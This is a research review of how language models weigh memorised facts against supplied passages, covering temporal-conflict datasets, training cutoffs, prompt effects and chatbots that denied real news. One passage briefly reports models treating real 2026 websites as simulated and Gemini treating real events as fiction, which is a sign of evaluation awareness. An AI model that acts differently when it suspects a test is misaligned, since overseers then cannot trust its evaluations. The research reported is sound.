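In *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (March 2026), Dey, Ounis and colleagues investigated why the two studies disagreed. They first repeated each study with its own data and method, and both results held. They did not retest the original LLaMA, the one model whose results had gone against MuLan's conclusion. They also corrected an error in DynamicQA's code, which had scored answers given without a passage against the false substitute as well as the true answer. This raised Llama 2 Chat's closed-book accuracy on static facts from 13.1% to 23.0%.

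They then applied each method to the other dataset. For DynamicQA, they turned the questions into unfinished statements and wrote five wordings of each, as in MuLan. MuLan had no passages, so they had Llama 3.3 70B write one in the style of Wikipedia for each fact. They kept a passage only if another model judged that it clearly supported the fact, checked 200 by hand, and then made altered versions using DynamicQA's procedure.

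These are the results for Llama 2 Chat, using MuLan's single-answer immutable facts as the unchanging group:

| Dataset | Measure | Unchanging facts | Changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicQA | Persuaded by a passage | 72.5% | 57.7% |
| DynamicQA | Successful "Imagine that" updates | 44.3% | 26.6% |
| MuLan | Persuaded by a passage | 70.4% | 79.5% |
| MuLan | Successful "Imagine that" updates | 38.7% | 52.4% |

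Whether models update changeable facts more readily than static ones depends on the dataset. With either method, Llama 2 Chat accepted fewer changes to DynamicQA's temporal facts than to its static facts, but more changes to MuLan's mutable facts than to its immutable ones. Results for other models are mostly similar. On DynamicQA, the two Falcon models also had lower update success for temporal facts, while the base version of Llama 2 showed almost no difference (55.1% and 55.8%). On MuLan, Qwen2 was persuaded on 64.2% of single-answer immutable facts and 68.6% of mutable ones.

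On MuLan, the persuaded shares add little evidence that mutable facts are easier to override. Half of the passages are unaltered, and a model that already knows an answer cannot be persuaded by a passage that agrees with it. Without a passage, Llama 2 Chat correctly answered 56.2% of MuLan's single-answer immutable questions and 38.6% of the mutable ones. If each question appeared with both the original and the altered passage, persuasion was impossible in about 28% of the immutable cases and 19% of the mutable ones. That difference of about 9 points is as large as the gap between the persuaded shares, 70.4% and 79.5%. The "Imagine that" test is better evidence because it used only facts the model knew and only false statements about them.

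On DynamicQA, the same correction would slightly widen the gap, because Llama 2 Chat correctly recalled more of the static facts (23.0%) than the temporal ones (17.7%). Most of the gap appears to come from cases where the model's answer matched neither the passage nor its earlier answer. These make up about 12% of static cases and 26% of temporal ones, after subtracting the persuaded cases, the stubborn cases and those where the model already agreed with the passage. The model was stubborn in only 3.6% of static cases and 7.4% of temporal ones. The 12% and 26% are rough estimates, because some of those answers may be the earlier answer reworded.

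Difficulty finding the answer in the passage could produce this pattern. An entry with several values, such as a film with three producers, probably attracts more edits than an entry with one and has a Wikipedia passage that names more people who could be the answer. Consistent with this, Llama 2 Chat gave the passage's answer for 84.8% of static facts but 66.0% of temporal ones. Nobody has checked whether the temporal passages do name more candidates.

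### Three sizes of Gemma

Dey and colleagues also ran the original tests on Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters to see whether the results depended on size.

| Model | DynamicQA persuaded, static | DynamicQA persuaded, temporal | MuLan updated, immutable with one answer | MuLan updated, mutable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 70.9% | 55.6% | 69.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.1% | 54.2% | 37.7% | 47.4% |
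| Gemma 3 12B | 74.5% | 59.5% | 43.8% | 43.7% |

DynamicQA's result held at every model size, with a gap of 15 to 18 points. MuLan's result appeared clearly only in the 4B model. Dey and colleagues describe mutable facts as harder to update in the 1B and 12B models, but the differences are 0.7 and 0.1 points, which are better described as no difference.

In all three models, mutable facts were still 12 to 23 points easier to update than immutable facts with several answers, such as borders and awards. Having several possible answers therefore doesn't explain why mutable facts are easier to update. But MuLan's finding depends partly on which immutable facts are used for comparison.

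### Why the datasets disagree

The most likely cause is that most of DynamicQA's temporal facts do not change. Dey and colleagues found that 1,369 of the 2,495 had an edit count of 2, one more than the static facts. The extra edit may only correct a spelling or replace a name with a synonym. DynamicQA also uses the same 16 relations for temporal and static facts, so its temporal group includes settled facts such as a film's director.

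The reason edited facts were harder to update is less clear. Dey and colleagues point out that the models were slightly more confident about DynamicQA's temporal facts than about its static ones, which could make them more resistant, but average confidence differed by only 0.01 to 0.04. Complicated entries and passages could also explain the resistance. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment with chat models, which also used PopQA, edit counts did not predict resistance, so the effect may depend on DynamicQA's passages or on the older, smaller models tested on it.

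MuLan has the opposite weakness. Its mutable facts belong to relations that do change, but its immutable facts belong to different relations, which also differ in other ways. Many mutable relations, such as head coach or chairperson, have people as their answers, while many immutable ones have places or languages. A random replacement can also be more absurd for some relations than for others. "Imagine that the continent of France is Africa" contradicts much of what a model has learned about France, whereas a wrong head coach contradicts much less. MuLan's result could therefore reflect how much of the model's other knowledge a replacement contradicts, rather than whether the fact changes over time.

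A better comparison would keep the relation the same and vary how often the answer has actually changed. Researchers could compare clubs that have had one head coach in the past ten years with clubs that have had eight, after checking that the model knows each club's current coach. DynamicQA keeps the relations the same but lacks a good measure of change, while MuLan identifies relations that change but compares them with different relations.

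### Which memorised answer a model gives

Both datasets test whether supplied text can override a memorised answer. When a fact has changed, the model also has to choose among its memorised answers, and it often gives an old one. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) introduced 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2 had a training cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts as of 2019.

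The model had learned some of the newer answers. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned it on questions with their 2022 answers, then tested it on questions from other Wikipedia pages. Its score for 2022 rose by up to 62%, although the fine-tuning had not taught it the answers in the test. Zhao and colleagues suggest the training text contained less about recent years, but they did not measure this.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, collected 8,746 changes of office from 2010 to 2024, including those of heads of state, chief executives and football coaches. For each change, they measured whether a base model gave a higher probability to the older or the newer holder, first with a plain question ("Who is the ...?") and then with a date ("As of 2020, who was the ...?"). The dates always fell within the newer holder's term. The last column below is derived from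 the other three.

| Model | Newer name preferred, plain question | Newer name preferred, with a date | Switched to the newer name | Switched to the older name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.0% | 47.5% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.6% | 47.6% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.0% | 49.7% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 50.5% | 7.3% | 2.8% |

With the plain question, the models preferred the older holder in 53% to 54% of cases. This is close to chance, as are the results with a date. In most cases, the models had probably learned too little about either person for the comparison to be informative. Even with a date, the newer name reached a fairly low probability threshold (about 5% per token) in only 28% of cases for the smallest model and 66% for Llama 3.1. These figures are therefore weak evidence that the models prefer older answers.

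The cases in which a date switched the model to the newer name are more informative, at least for the larger models, which switched in the right direction far more often than in the wrong one. Hossain and colleagues dropped the cases below the threshold and tried other prompts on the rest. Starting the question with "In 2020:" or another suitable year recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of them. The researchers had selected these cases because a date worked, so this mostly shows that the effect survives a change of wording. Asking for "the current, most up-to-date fact" worked less well than giving a year, recovering the newer name in only 15% to 42% of cases.

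Outdated answers don't seem to come from placing the present in the wrong year. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimated the current year implied by 13 models' verb tenses, and it differed from the training cutoff by only 0.85 years on average. A model can therefore use tenses that fit 2020 and still name an office-holder from years earlier. Supplying a date doesn't always help. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) reports that dates far outside the period when a fact was true could still mislead models that seemed to know the fact well.

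Hossain and colleagues suggest that models give an older answer instead of a newer one when the older one appeared more often in training. Their results by year fit this idea. For the three larger models, a date most often recovered the newer name when the change happened in 2020 or 2021. By the cutoff, the previous holder of an office that changed hands in those years would usually have had several years of coverage and the new one much less. But the researchers did not count how often either name appeared in any training text, and they describe their test as indirect. Age and repetition usually go together, so separating their effects requires exceptions, such as a president who served for six months before a successor who served for eight years. If repetition matters more than age, a model should name the successor. Researchers could count the claims about each president in the training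 text of the open OLMo models.

### Changeability and recency

DynamicQA and MuLan provide little evidence about recency, because neither sorts facts by when they last changed. MuLan groups an office that got a new holder a month before a model's training cutoff with one that got a new holder ten years earlier. DynamicQA's edit counts don't show when the changes happened either. The false answers are also substitutes from other subjects or similar entities, so accepting one is different from accepting a real successor.

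The two properties could even have opposite effects. A model may readily accept a new head coach because coaches change often, but keep naming one who has held the post for fifteen years and appears in thousands of articles. To measure the effect of recency, researchers would need to keep the relation fixed, record how long before the cutoff each answer last changed, and show the models a passage that contradicts the memorised answer. Hossain and colleagues' records contain suitable dates, but their experiments used no passages. Researchers could also use those records to test whether a passage naming the real successor works better when the model has already learned that name, which it can't have done for changes it never saw in training.

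## Events after the training cutoff

A model cannot recall events from after its training cutoff, so it usually has no correct memorised answer to compare with a passage about them. If models follow such passages more often, the cause may be the event's date or the missing answer. Testing a model on an event from before the cutoff that it never learned, such as one from 2021, can help separate these causes. If only the missing answer matters, the model should follow a false passage about that event as readily as one about an event after the cutoff.

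### False answers before and after the cutoff

FutureBench allows this comparison because it groups earlier and later events separately. For each question, Lai and Huang had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write three news-style passages of similar length. One supports the correct answer, one supports a plausible false answer and one contains neither. In their baseline prompt, they ask the model for the answer it believes, warn it that the passage may be wrong or irrelevant, and tell it to abstain if neither its memory nor the passage is enough.

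With this prompt, models adopted false answers far more often for events after the cutoff. The rate rose from 42.7% to 92.0% in GPT-5.1, from 33.9% to 80.5% in o4-mini and from 79.9% to 93.4% in DeepSeek-V3. The share of questions the models could answer unaided fell from 41–78% for events before the cutoff to 1–10% for events after it.

That loss of knowledge would raise adoption even if dates had no effect. After the cutoff, GPT-5.1 knew only 4.6% of the answers. If it had kept its earlier adoption rates for known and unknown questions (33.1% and 76.4%), its overall rate would have been

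0.046 × 33.1% + 0.954 × 76.4% = 74.4%

The table gives the same calculation for all five models that Lai and Huang tested on both groups of events.

| Model | Before cutoff, known | Before cutoff, not known | Before cutoff, all | After cutoff, predicted | After cutoff, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2% | 91.6% | 79.9% | 91.2% | 93.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% | 92.8% | 80.8% | 92.4% | 88.8% |
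| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.1% | 94.0% | 82.1% | 93.0% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1% | 76.4% | 42.7% | 74.4% | 92.0% |
| o4-mini | 21.9% | 53.8% | 33.9% | 50.6% | 80.5% |

For DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1-mini, the prediction is within four points of the actual rate, so recency seems to have little or no effect beyond the model's lack of an answer. Missing knowledge accounts for about 32 of the 49 points for GPT-5.1, but only 17 of the 47 for o4-mini.

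The rest of the rise in GPT-5.1 and o4-mini could be an effect of recency, since a model might disregard its memory when it sees a date after its cutoff. But the rise could also come from partial knowledge of the earlier events. A model that can't name the winner of a 2021 election may still have learned that the person named in the passage lost. It can't have such partial knowledge of an election that was absent from its training data.

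Models can abstain on things they have learned, so the closed-book test can miss such knowledge, particularly as its prompt includes an instruction to abstain if the model doesn't know. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a case from 2025 in which a model answered that it knew of no events from November 2023 onward. When the prompt mentioned that cutoff, the model produced information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November 2023, which was announced only a week beforehand. Training to follow instructions may make such denials more likely. After that training, the OLMo2 models studied by van Adrichem and colleagues refused 54% of the prompts about the latest holder of a title or host of an event.

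Partial knowledge is not a complete explanation either. GPT-4.1-mini knew 60% of the earlier answers, almost as many as o4-mini (62%), but its adoption rate shows no unexplained rise. Unlike GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini reasons before it answers, which may help it use a partly remembered fact to reject a false claim.

The questions in the earlier and later groups also differ in topic and difficulty, as Lai and Huang warn. Some of the later ones can be answered from older text. For example, o4-mini could answer that Microsoft had ended support for Windows 10 in October 2025, because Microsoft had announced the date years in advance. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found the same problem in fact-checking, where some claims published in late 2025 rested on facts that models had already learned. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which estimates where a model's knowledge ends, better avoids this problem. Nobody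 could have correctly answered its 1,713 questions, such as when an actor died, before the news reported the events.

A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, could provide a much cleaner comparison because its training text covers the dates of every event in FutureBench's later group. Researchers could give it the same questions and passages as GPT-5.1 and use the earlier events, which precede both cutoffs, to measure how the models differ in general. If GPT-6 Astra resisted more false answers about the later events than GPT-5.1 did, but only where it knew the correct answer, missing knowledge would explain the effect of recency. Lai and Huang designed the benchmark for this kind of reuse but have not yet run the comparison.

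### Checking a passage while giving it priority

Instructions can change which source a model follows, and in FutureBench they also change how much the training cutoff appears to matter. Lai and Huang's second prompt tells the model to check whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, base its answer mainly on the passage, and abstain if the passage is unreliable.

For events before the cutoff, this prompt made models adopt more false answers. The rate rose from 42.7% to 74.8% in GPT-5.1 and from 33.9% to 87.0% in o4-mini, mostly on questions they had answered correctly with the baseline prompt. In o4-mini, the gap between events before and after the cutoff shrank from 47 points to 7. In Llama 4 Maverick, the gap reversed, with 86.8% adoption before the cutoff and 76.9% after it. Whether models follow passages more for recent events therefore depends on the prompt.

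For events after the cutoff, the results varied more:

| Model | False answer adopted, baseline | False answer adopted, with check | Correct answer from true passage, baseline | Correct answer from true passage, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.4% | 89.0% | 82.7% | 63.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 76.9% | 82.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.1% | 94.0% | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.0% | 91.2% | 86.9% | 78.0% |
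| o4-mini | 80.5% | 94.2% | 86.2% | 83.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.6% | 60.9% | 71.6% | 56.0% |

The check made the models more cautious about all passages and did not help any of them tell true news from false. Where it reduced the adoption of false answers, it reduced correct answers from true passages by more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped adopting the false answer on 247 questions, but it abstained on 243 of them and answered four correctly.

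With the baseline prompt, four of the six models adopted false answers from false passages more often than they gave correct answers from true ones. This may be because the correct answers came from an existing question set, while the false ones were made up for this test and may have been easier to state in a short passage.

To separate the check from the priority rule, Lai and Huang gave five models a prompt that told them to prioritize the passage but didn't ask for a check. On 902 questions about events from December 2025 to April 2026, adoption rose in every model, from 82.3% to 97.3% in o4-mini and from 90.7% to 96.7% in Llama 4 Maverick. Adoption was lower in all five when the prompt also asked for a check, by 1.8 points in o4-mini and 17.5 in Llama. The priority rule therefore seems to raise adoption, and the check seems to reduce it. The prompts also differ in other wording, so these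 effect sizes are approximate.

A prompt that warned of deliberately misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge worked much better for earlier events than for later ones, because the model has no memory of later events to rely on. On questions that GPT-5.1 knew, the prompt lowered adoption from 33.1% to 12.9% and hardly changed accuracy with true passages. For later events, Lai and Huang tested the prompt only on o4-mini, where it lowered adoption from 82.3% to 75.2%.

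### Facts that changed in 2025

FutureBench's false passages concern events, and most of its later questions have no older answer that a model could confuse with the new one. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) tested facts that had recently changed. Its dataset, WikiRecentChanges, was drawn from a copy of Wikidata dated 3 December 2025. It contains about 2,350 "updated" facts dated to 2025, such as a footballer's new club or a new chairperson, and 2,381 "stable" facts of kinds that rarely change, such as birthplaces. Unlike DynamicQA and MuLan, it selects changing facts by the date of the change.

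For each fact, the model Qwen3-14B wrote one short passage with the true answer and another with a plausible false one. A passage about the baseball player Juan Soto might correctly name the New York Mets as his team or wrongly name the San Diego Padres. The prompt instructed models to judge whether the passage was trustworthy and not to use it just because it was provided.

Seven of the eight models adopted false passages about stable facts more often than they accepted true passages about updated ones. A model that could distinguish the two kinds of fact should instead accept Soto's new team and reject a false birthplace. The rates for false and true passages were 87.2% and 80.5% for Qwen3-8B, and 91.3% and 78.5% for OLMo-3-7B. The exception was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, at 57.8% and 63.7%.

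Wallat and colleagues nevertheless report that models accepted true passages more readily for updated facts. They define acceptance as the gain in correct answers over the closed-book test, so it depends on how much the model already knew. Without a passage, GPT-OSS-120B answered 57.0% of the stable questions correctly and 11.5% of the updated ones. True passages raised these figures to 93.7% and 63.7%. The gain was larger for updated facts (52 points against 37), although the model gave the passage's answer much less often for them than for stable ones.

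Their appendix separates questions by whether the model had answered correctly without a passage, which allows a fairer comparison. For updated facts, "not known" in the table below means the model did not already give the 2025 answer.

| Model | False passage adopted: stable, known | False passage adopted: stable, not known | False passage adopted: updated, not known | True passage accepted: stable, not known | True passage accepted: updated, not known |
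|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.2% | 97.4% | 91.9% | 90.7% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.0% | 93.8% | 85.5% | 90.1% | 76.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 64.3% | 82.8% | 75.2% | 82.9% | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 91.2% | 95.4% | 88.7% | 91.6% | 83.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.7% | 95.4% | 86.0% | 91.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.6% | 94.4% | 86.5% | 91.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.2% | 74.5% | 44.7% | 87.1% | 50.0% |
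| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.0% | 77.4% | 61.0% | 88.3% | 60.9% |

Wallat and colleagues conclude that knowing the answer made little difference to how often models adopted false passages, which is roughly true of Gemma and the DeepSeek model but not of the GPT-OSS models. The GPT-OSS models adopted false passages about stable facts 34 to 36 points less often when they knew the answer, close to the 43-point difference for GPT-5.1 in FutureBench.

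When the models did not know the answer, all eight followed passages less often for updated facts than for stable ones, whether the passage was true or false. A general tendency to trust text about recent changes would produce the opposite result. On FutureBench, by contrast, GPT-5.1 and o4-mini followed false passages more often for later events, even after allowing for what they knew.

Old answers from memory explain only a small part of the difference. When given a true passage about an updated fact that it could not supply from memory, GPT-OSS-120B repeated its closed-book answer 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.4% for stable facts. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 6.9% and 6.0%. At least a third of GPT-OSS-20B's answers to these questions about updated facts matched neither its closed-book answer nor either of the two prepared answers. The paper doesn't report what those other answers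 were.

Some may have been correct answers that the scoring missed. A fifth of the updated facts concern awards, and someone who wins an award in 2025 may have won others before. The stable group is also a problem because it includes political parties, religions and citizenships, which people do change. As in MuLan, the comparison is between different kinds of question. But flaws in the questions can't fully explain the GPT-OSS models' low acceptance rates, because Gemma accepted 82.8% of true passages on the same kind of facts.

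The GPT-OSS models may also have rejected some passages because of their dates. Wallat and colleagues tested this by starting the prompt with the current date and the model's training cutoff. GPT-OSS-20B then accepted 63.8% of true passages about updated facts, up from 51.5%, so some of its reluctance depended on dates. However, it also adopted false passages more often (54.0%, up from 44.7%), so the dates made it more open to new information without helping it judge whether that information was true.

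Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme reluctance in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*. They invented events for 2030 to 2035, including elections, typhoons and a World Cup. Across several methods that retrieve facts for the model, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 72.5% of questions even when it had the relevant facts. The future dates may have contributed, but many of the questions require linking about three facts, which is hard for a small model whatever the dates. Repeating the test with the same invented events set in the past would show how much the dates matter.

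### What models write about change

Six of the eight models write out their reasoning before they answer. Wallat and colleagues used Qwen3-14B to flag responses in which a model decided whether to trust a passage by considering whether the fact was likely to change. With the standard prompt, it flagged 3% to 36% of responses about updated facts, depending on the model, and at most 1.3% of those about stable facts. The rates were almost identical for true and false passages.

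The contrast may partly reflect dates in the passages. Qwen3-14B, which classified the responses, was told to count reasoning about the training cutoff as reasoning about change, although one example in its instructions treats a mention of the cutoff as not counting. A response could therefore be put in this category because the model noticed the year 2025 in a passage, even if it never considered whether footballers change clubs. Qwen3-14B agreed with a human on 94% of 50 sampled responses, which suggests it made few errors but doesn't establish what the category measures.

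When the researchers also asked models to emphasise whether an answer would change over time, the models reasoned about this much more often. In GPT-OSS-120B, such reasoning rose from 20% to 61% of responses to true passages about updated facts, and the share of these passages that the model accepted rose from 63.7% to 74.5%. But the share of false passages about updated facts that it accepted rose even more, from 60.6% to 74.1%. Its answers about stable facts hardly changed.

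Better use of this reasoning could not have prevented the first of these errors, because knowing that players change teams makes both the Mets and the Padres believable. The models failed on stable facts, where the reasoning should help because a claim that someone's birthplace has changed is suspicious.

To find out why, Wallat and colleagues divided the reasoning into steps and examined 1,000 responses of each kind from a small and a large model:

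| Share of responses in which the model ... | Qwen3-8B, stable fact, false passage | Qwen3-8B, updated fact, true passage | GPT-OSS-120B, stable fact, false passage | GPT-OSS-120B, updated fact, true passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noticed a conflict with its memory | 16.8% | 10.2% | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| considered whether the fact changes | 16.9% | 29.4% | 79.0% | 90.9% |
| used this to decide about the passage | 3.1% | 25.3% | 3.5% | 62.9% |

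The researchers chose the stable questions so that each model could answer half of them correctly from memory. Qwen3-8B detected a conflict in only 17% of cases, so it usually failed at the first step. GPT-OSS-120B detected one in 42%, not far below the 50% where it had a correct answer to compare with the passage. It also assessed whether the fact could change in 79% of cases, but it almost never used this to reject the false passage, so it could identify birthplaces as unchanging and still give the wrong one.

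Wallat and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer. Their shifted-date test somewhat supports the idea that models discuss change when a prompt seems far from their training. Moving the dates in the prompt and passage five or ten years into the future made Qwen3-8B mention change more often, but moving them one year made it do so slightly less often. They did not report whether the extra reasoning improved its answers.

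### Assistants that denied the news

Chatbots have also rejected true statements about the present. Whether these cases are conflicts between memory and context depends on what text the model was given. An assistant that didn't search may have had only the user's question.

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release, and the model would not accept that the year was 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, its training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that the model dismissed Karpathy's attempts to prove the date and suggested that he was trying to mislead it. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a reprint of a TechCrunch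 report, the model accepted the date after a Google search and described its state as "temporal shock".

This was a real conflict between context and memory, because Karpathy's statements were in the prompt and contradicted what the model assumed. Gemini rejected his statements but accepted search results. The difference in source may explain this, though the search also added new evidence.

In the second case, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. That morning, the magazine WIRED asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the search service Perplexity, why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. ChatGPT's reply began "That didn't happen", according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* reports that Perplexity also denied the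 event, while Claude and Gemini did not.

WIRED attributed the denials to training cutoffs (September 2024 for this version of ChatGPT). The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers concluded that ChatGPT had probably failed to search the first time. Perplexity's spokesperson said its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and may have devoted less computation to it.

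If ChatGPT did not search, the only text supporting the capture was the user's question, which assumed it had happened. Its denial would then show that it followed memory over a user's assumption, rather than over news reports. The retest supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because two more days of coverage had also made the event easier to find.

The companies' published guidance largely leaves the decision to search to the software. CJR quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT chooses whether to search based on the question, and Anthropic as saying that web search gives Claude access to information beyond its cutoff. Users can't tell from either statement whether a particular answer used current information, and companies don't disclose how their systems decide when to search. Stating the date and cutoff in the prompt, as Wallat and colleagues did, may make a model more likely to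 accept a new event, but it doesn't provide information about the event.

Later reports are harder to interpret. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, describes ChatGPT still disputing in April that Maduro had been captured, but this is one user's account. Search results don't always correct a model either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) includes a few cases in which Anthropic's model took consistent 2026 dates on live websites as evidence that the sites were simulated. Models can also use recent text without accepting it as true. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes Gemini editing a newsletter about real events of 2025 while its reasoning treated them as fiction.

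Systematic tests with search find that the main problem is instead conflicting text in the search results. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on difficult questions about fast-changing facts. Search raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4 from 48.6% to 70.1% and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 34.0% to 64.6%. To explain the remaining errors, the researchers gave a model only the documents needed for the answer, then added the rest of its search results. Most failures came after the search had found the necessary information, and the main cause was conflicting text, such as an outdated page or a newer page about a slightly different question. Because these conflicts are largely between documents, the errors don't show that models followed memory over context.

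Older pages can even cause a model to get a question wrong that it answered correctly without them. In *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, Özer and Yıldız (2025) asked models questions such as which team LeBron James played for in 2014. Llama 3.1 70B answered some of these questions correctly without any text. When given a version of the subject's Wikipedia page from about the right time, it still answered 83% of them correctly. With the latest version, which covers more years, it answered 76% correctly.

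### Why these cases give no rate

Two of the four chatbots WIRED tested denied Maduro's capture, but the sample is too small and selective to show how often chatbots deny recent events. Even if the four replies were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval around 50% would run from about 7% to 93%. They weren't random, because all four concerned one startling event at one time of day, and a correct answer would have made a less interesting story. Users likewise post the conversations that go wrong and rarely mention the others. Estimating a rate would require a list of events chosen in advance, repeated questions to each product over several days, and a record of whether each reply used search.

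*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether evidence corrects models' wrong answers about new events. Sun and colleagues collected 3,995 true claims about events after the cutoffs of seven models, keeping only claims that models judged incorrectly without evidence. Because of this selection, the data can't be used to estimate how often models deny new events. Models generally accepted evidence more readily when it filled in missing information or updated old information than when it contradicted a confident mistake. On older claims from fact-checking sites, accurate evidence corrected only 25% to 44% of the confident mistakes, depending on the model.

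The new claims were all true, while the older set included false ones, so the comparison does not isolate recency. But it suggests that a model's denial of an event, made without evidence, is a poor guide to how the model would treat a news report. That helps reconcile the anecdotes with FutureBench, where models adopted most false passages about events after their cutoffs, because ChatGPT apparently had no passage about Maduro.

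### Surprise

FutureBench's false answers were also plausible, whereas the capture of President Maduro by a foreign army was startling. His capture was both recent and surprising, so we can't tell from this case which one mattered. The two don't always occur together, since a favourite's recent win in a scheduled match is unsurprising and some older events are surprising. The start of a new year is also unsurprising, so Gemini's dispute with Karpathy is better explained by a mistaken assumption about the present date.

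Models can reject a true account because it seems improbable. In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026), a model labelled a video of a real construction accident as fake on the grounds that the injury was "highly improbable". In another case, a model searched for reports of an asteroid hitting the moon, found none and correctly labelled the video false. The same reasoning would fail in the first minutes after a real event, before any reports exist. Suspicion can still be warranted when the event is real. Dirga (2026), in *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos*, confirms the capture but finds that many of the widely shared images of it were fabricated.

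*ClashEval* found that models follow a document less often when its claim is further from the truth, but all of its questions had answers that a model could have learned. To separate the effects of surprise and recency, researchers could choose sports matches from before and after a model's cutoff, use bookmakers' odds to identify expected results and upsets, and write similar reports of each. They could then measure how often the model follows the reports of matches whose results it doesn't know. Comparing upsets with expected results would show the effect of surprise, and comparing earlier and later matches with similar odds would show the effect of recency.

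## Models trained on constructed text

Countries that are mentioned often in natural text also differ from rarely mentioned ones in size, wealth and other ways, so a correlation between training frequency and a model's answers can't prove that frequency is the cause. To test whether it is, researchers write the training text themselves and train a small model on it from scratch. They can invent thousands of people, give each one a random birthplace and choose how many times the text states it. If the model keeps its memorised answers more often for the people who appeared most, even when the context contradicts those answers, the number of appearances must be the cause, because the people don't differ systematically in any other way.

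*How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the main experiment of this kind on conflicts between memory and context. The idea of varying how unevenly items appear came from earlier work on image labelling.

### Zipf distributions and handwritten characters

In ordinary text, a few words appear constantly and most are rare. A Zipf distribution describes this pattern with a single number, the exponent α. If *x* is an item's rank (1 for the most common), then

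share of the item at rank *x* is proportional to 1 / *x*^α

With an exponent of 1, the second most common item appears half as often as the first, and the third appears a third as often. For a text with only five items, the shares would be:

| Exponent | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 43.8% | 21.9% | 14.6% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
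| 2 | 68.3% | 17.1% | 7.6% | 4.3% | 2.7% |

Words in natural languages have an exponent of about 1.

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to label handwritten characters. Each training sequence showed eight characters with their labels and then one without. A character kept the same label throughout training, and in most sequences the last character also appeared three times among the eight, so the model could either memorise its label or copy it from the sequence. The researchers tested memory by asking for the label of a character from training that was not among the eight, and tested copying by using new characters with randomly assigned labels.

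When all characters were equally common, the models learned to copy labels but not to memorise them. As the exponent rose, they memorised the labels of common characters and became worse at copying. With an exponent of 1 they did both well, although their recall stayed at chance for the less common characters. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) gives a theory that fits this result, in which a model learns to use context from rare classes and memorises common ones because it sees enough examples of them.

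Later work showed that models may not keep both abilities. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained the same kind of model for up to 50 million steps instead of 500,000. Copying improved, then disappeared as memorised labels slowly replaced it, even though copying would have solved every training sequence. An exponent of 1 delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, and with an exponent of 2 the models never learned to copy. A penalty on large weights seemed to preserve copying. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* adds that the final strategy is a hybrid that still depends partly on context.

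Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, studied words rather than images. Their model had to decide whether a word was a noun or an adjective, which it could memorise or work out from the word's position. When a word was in the wrong position, as in "The happy is dog", the model tended to classify common words from memory and rare ones from position. Early in training, it could also use position to classify words it had never encountered, but however uneven the word frequencies were, it soon lost this ability. Repeatedly resetting the model's stored representations of words for a limited number of steps preserved it.

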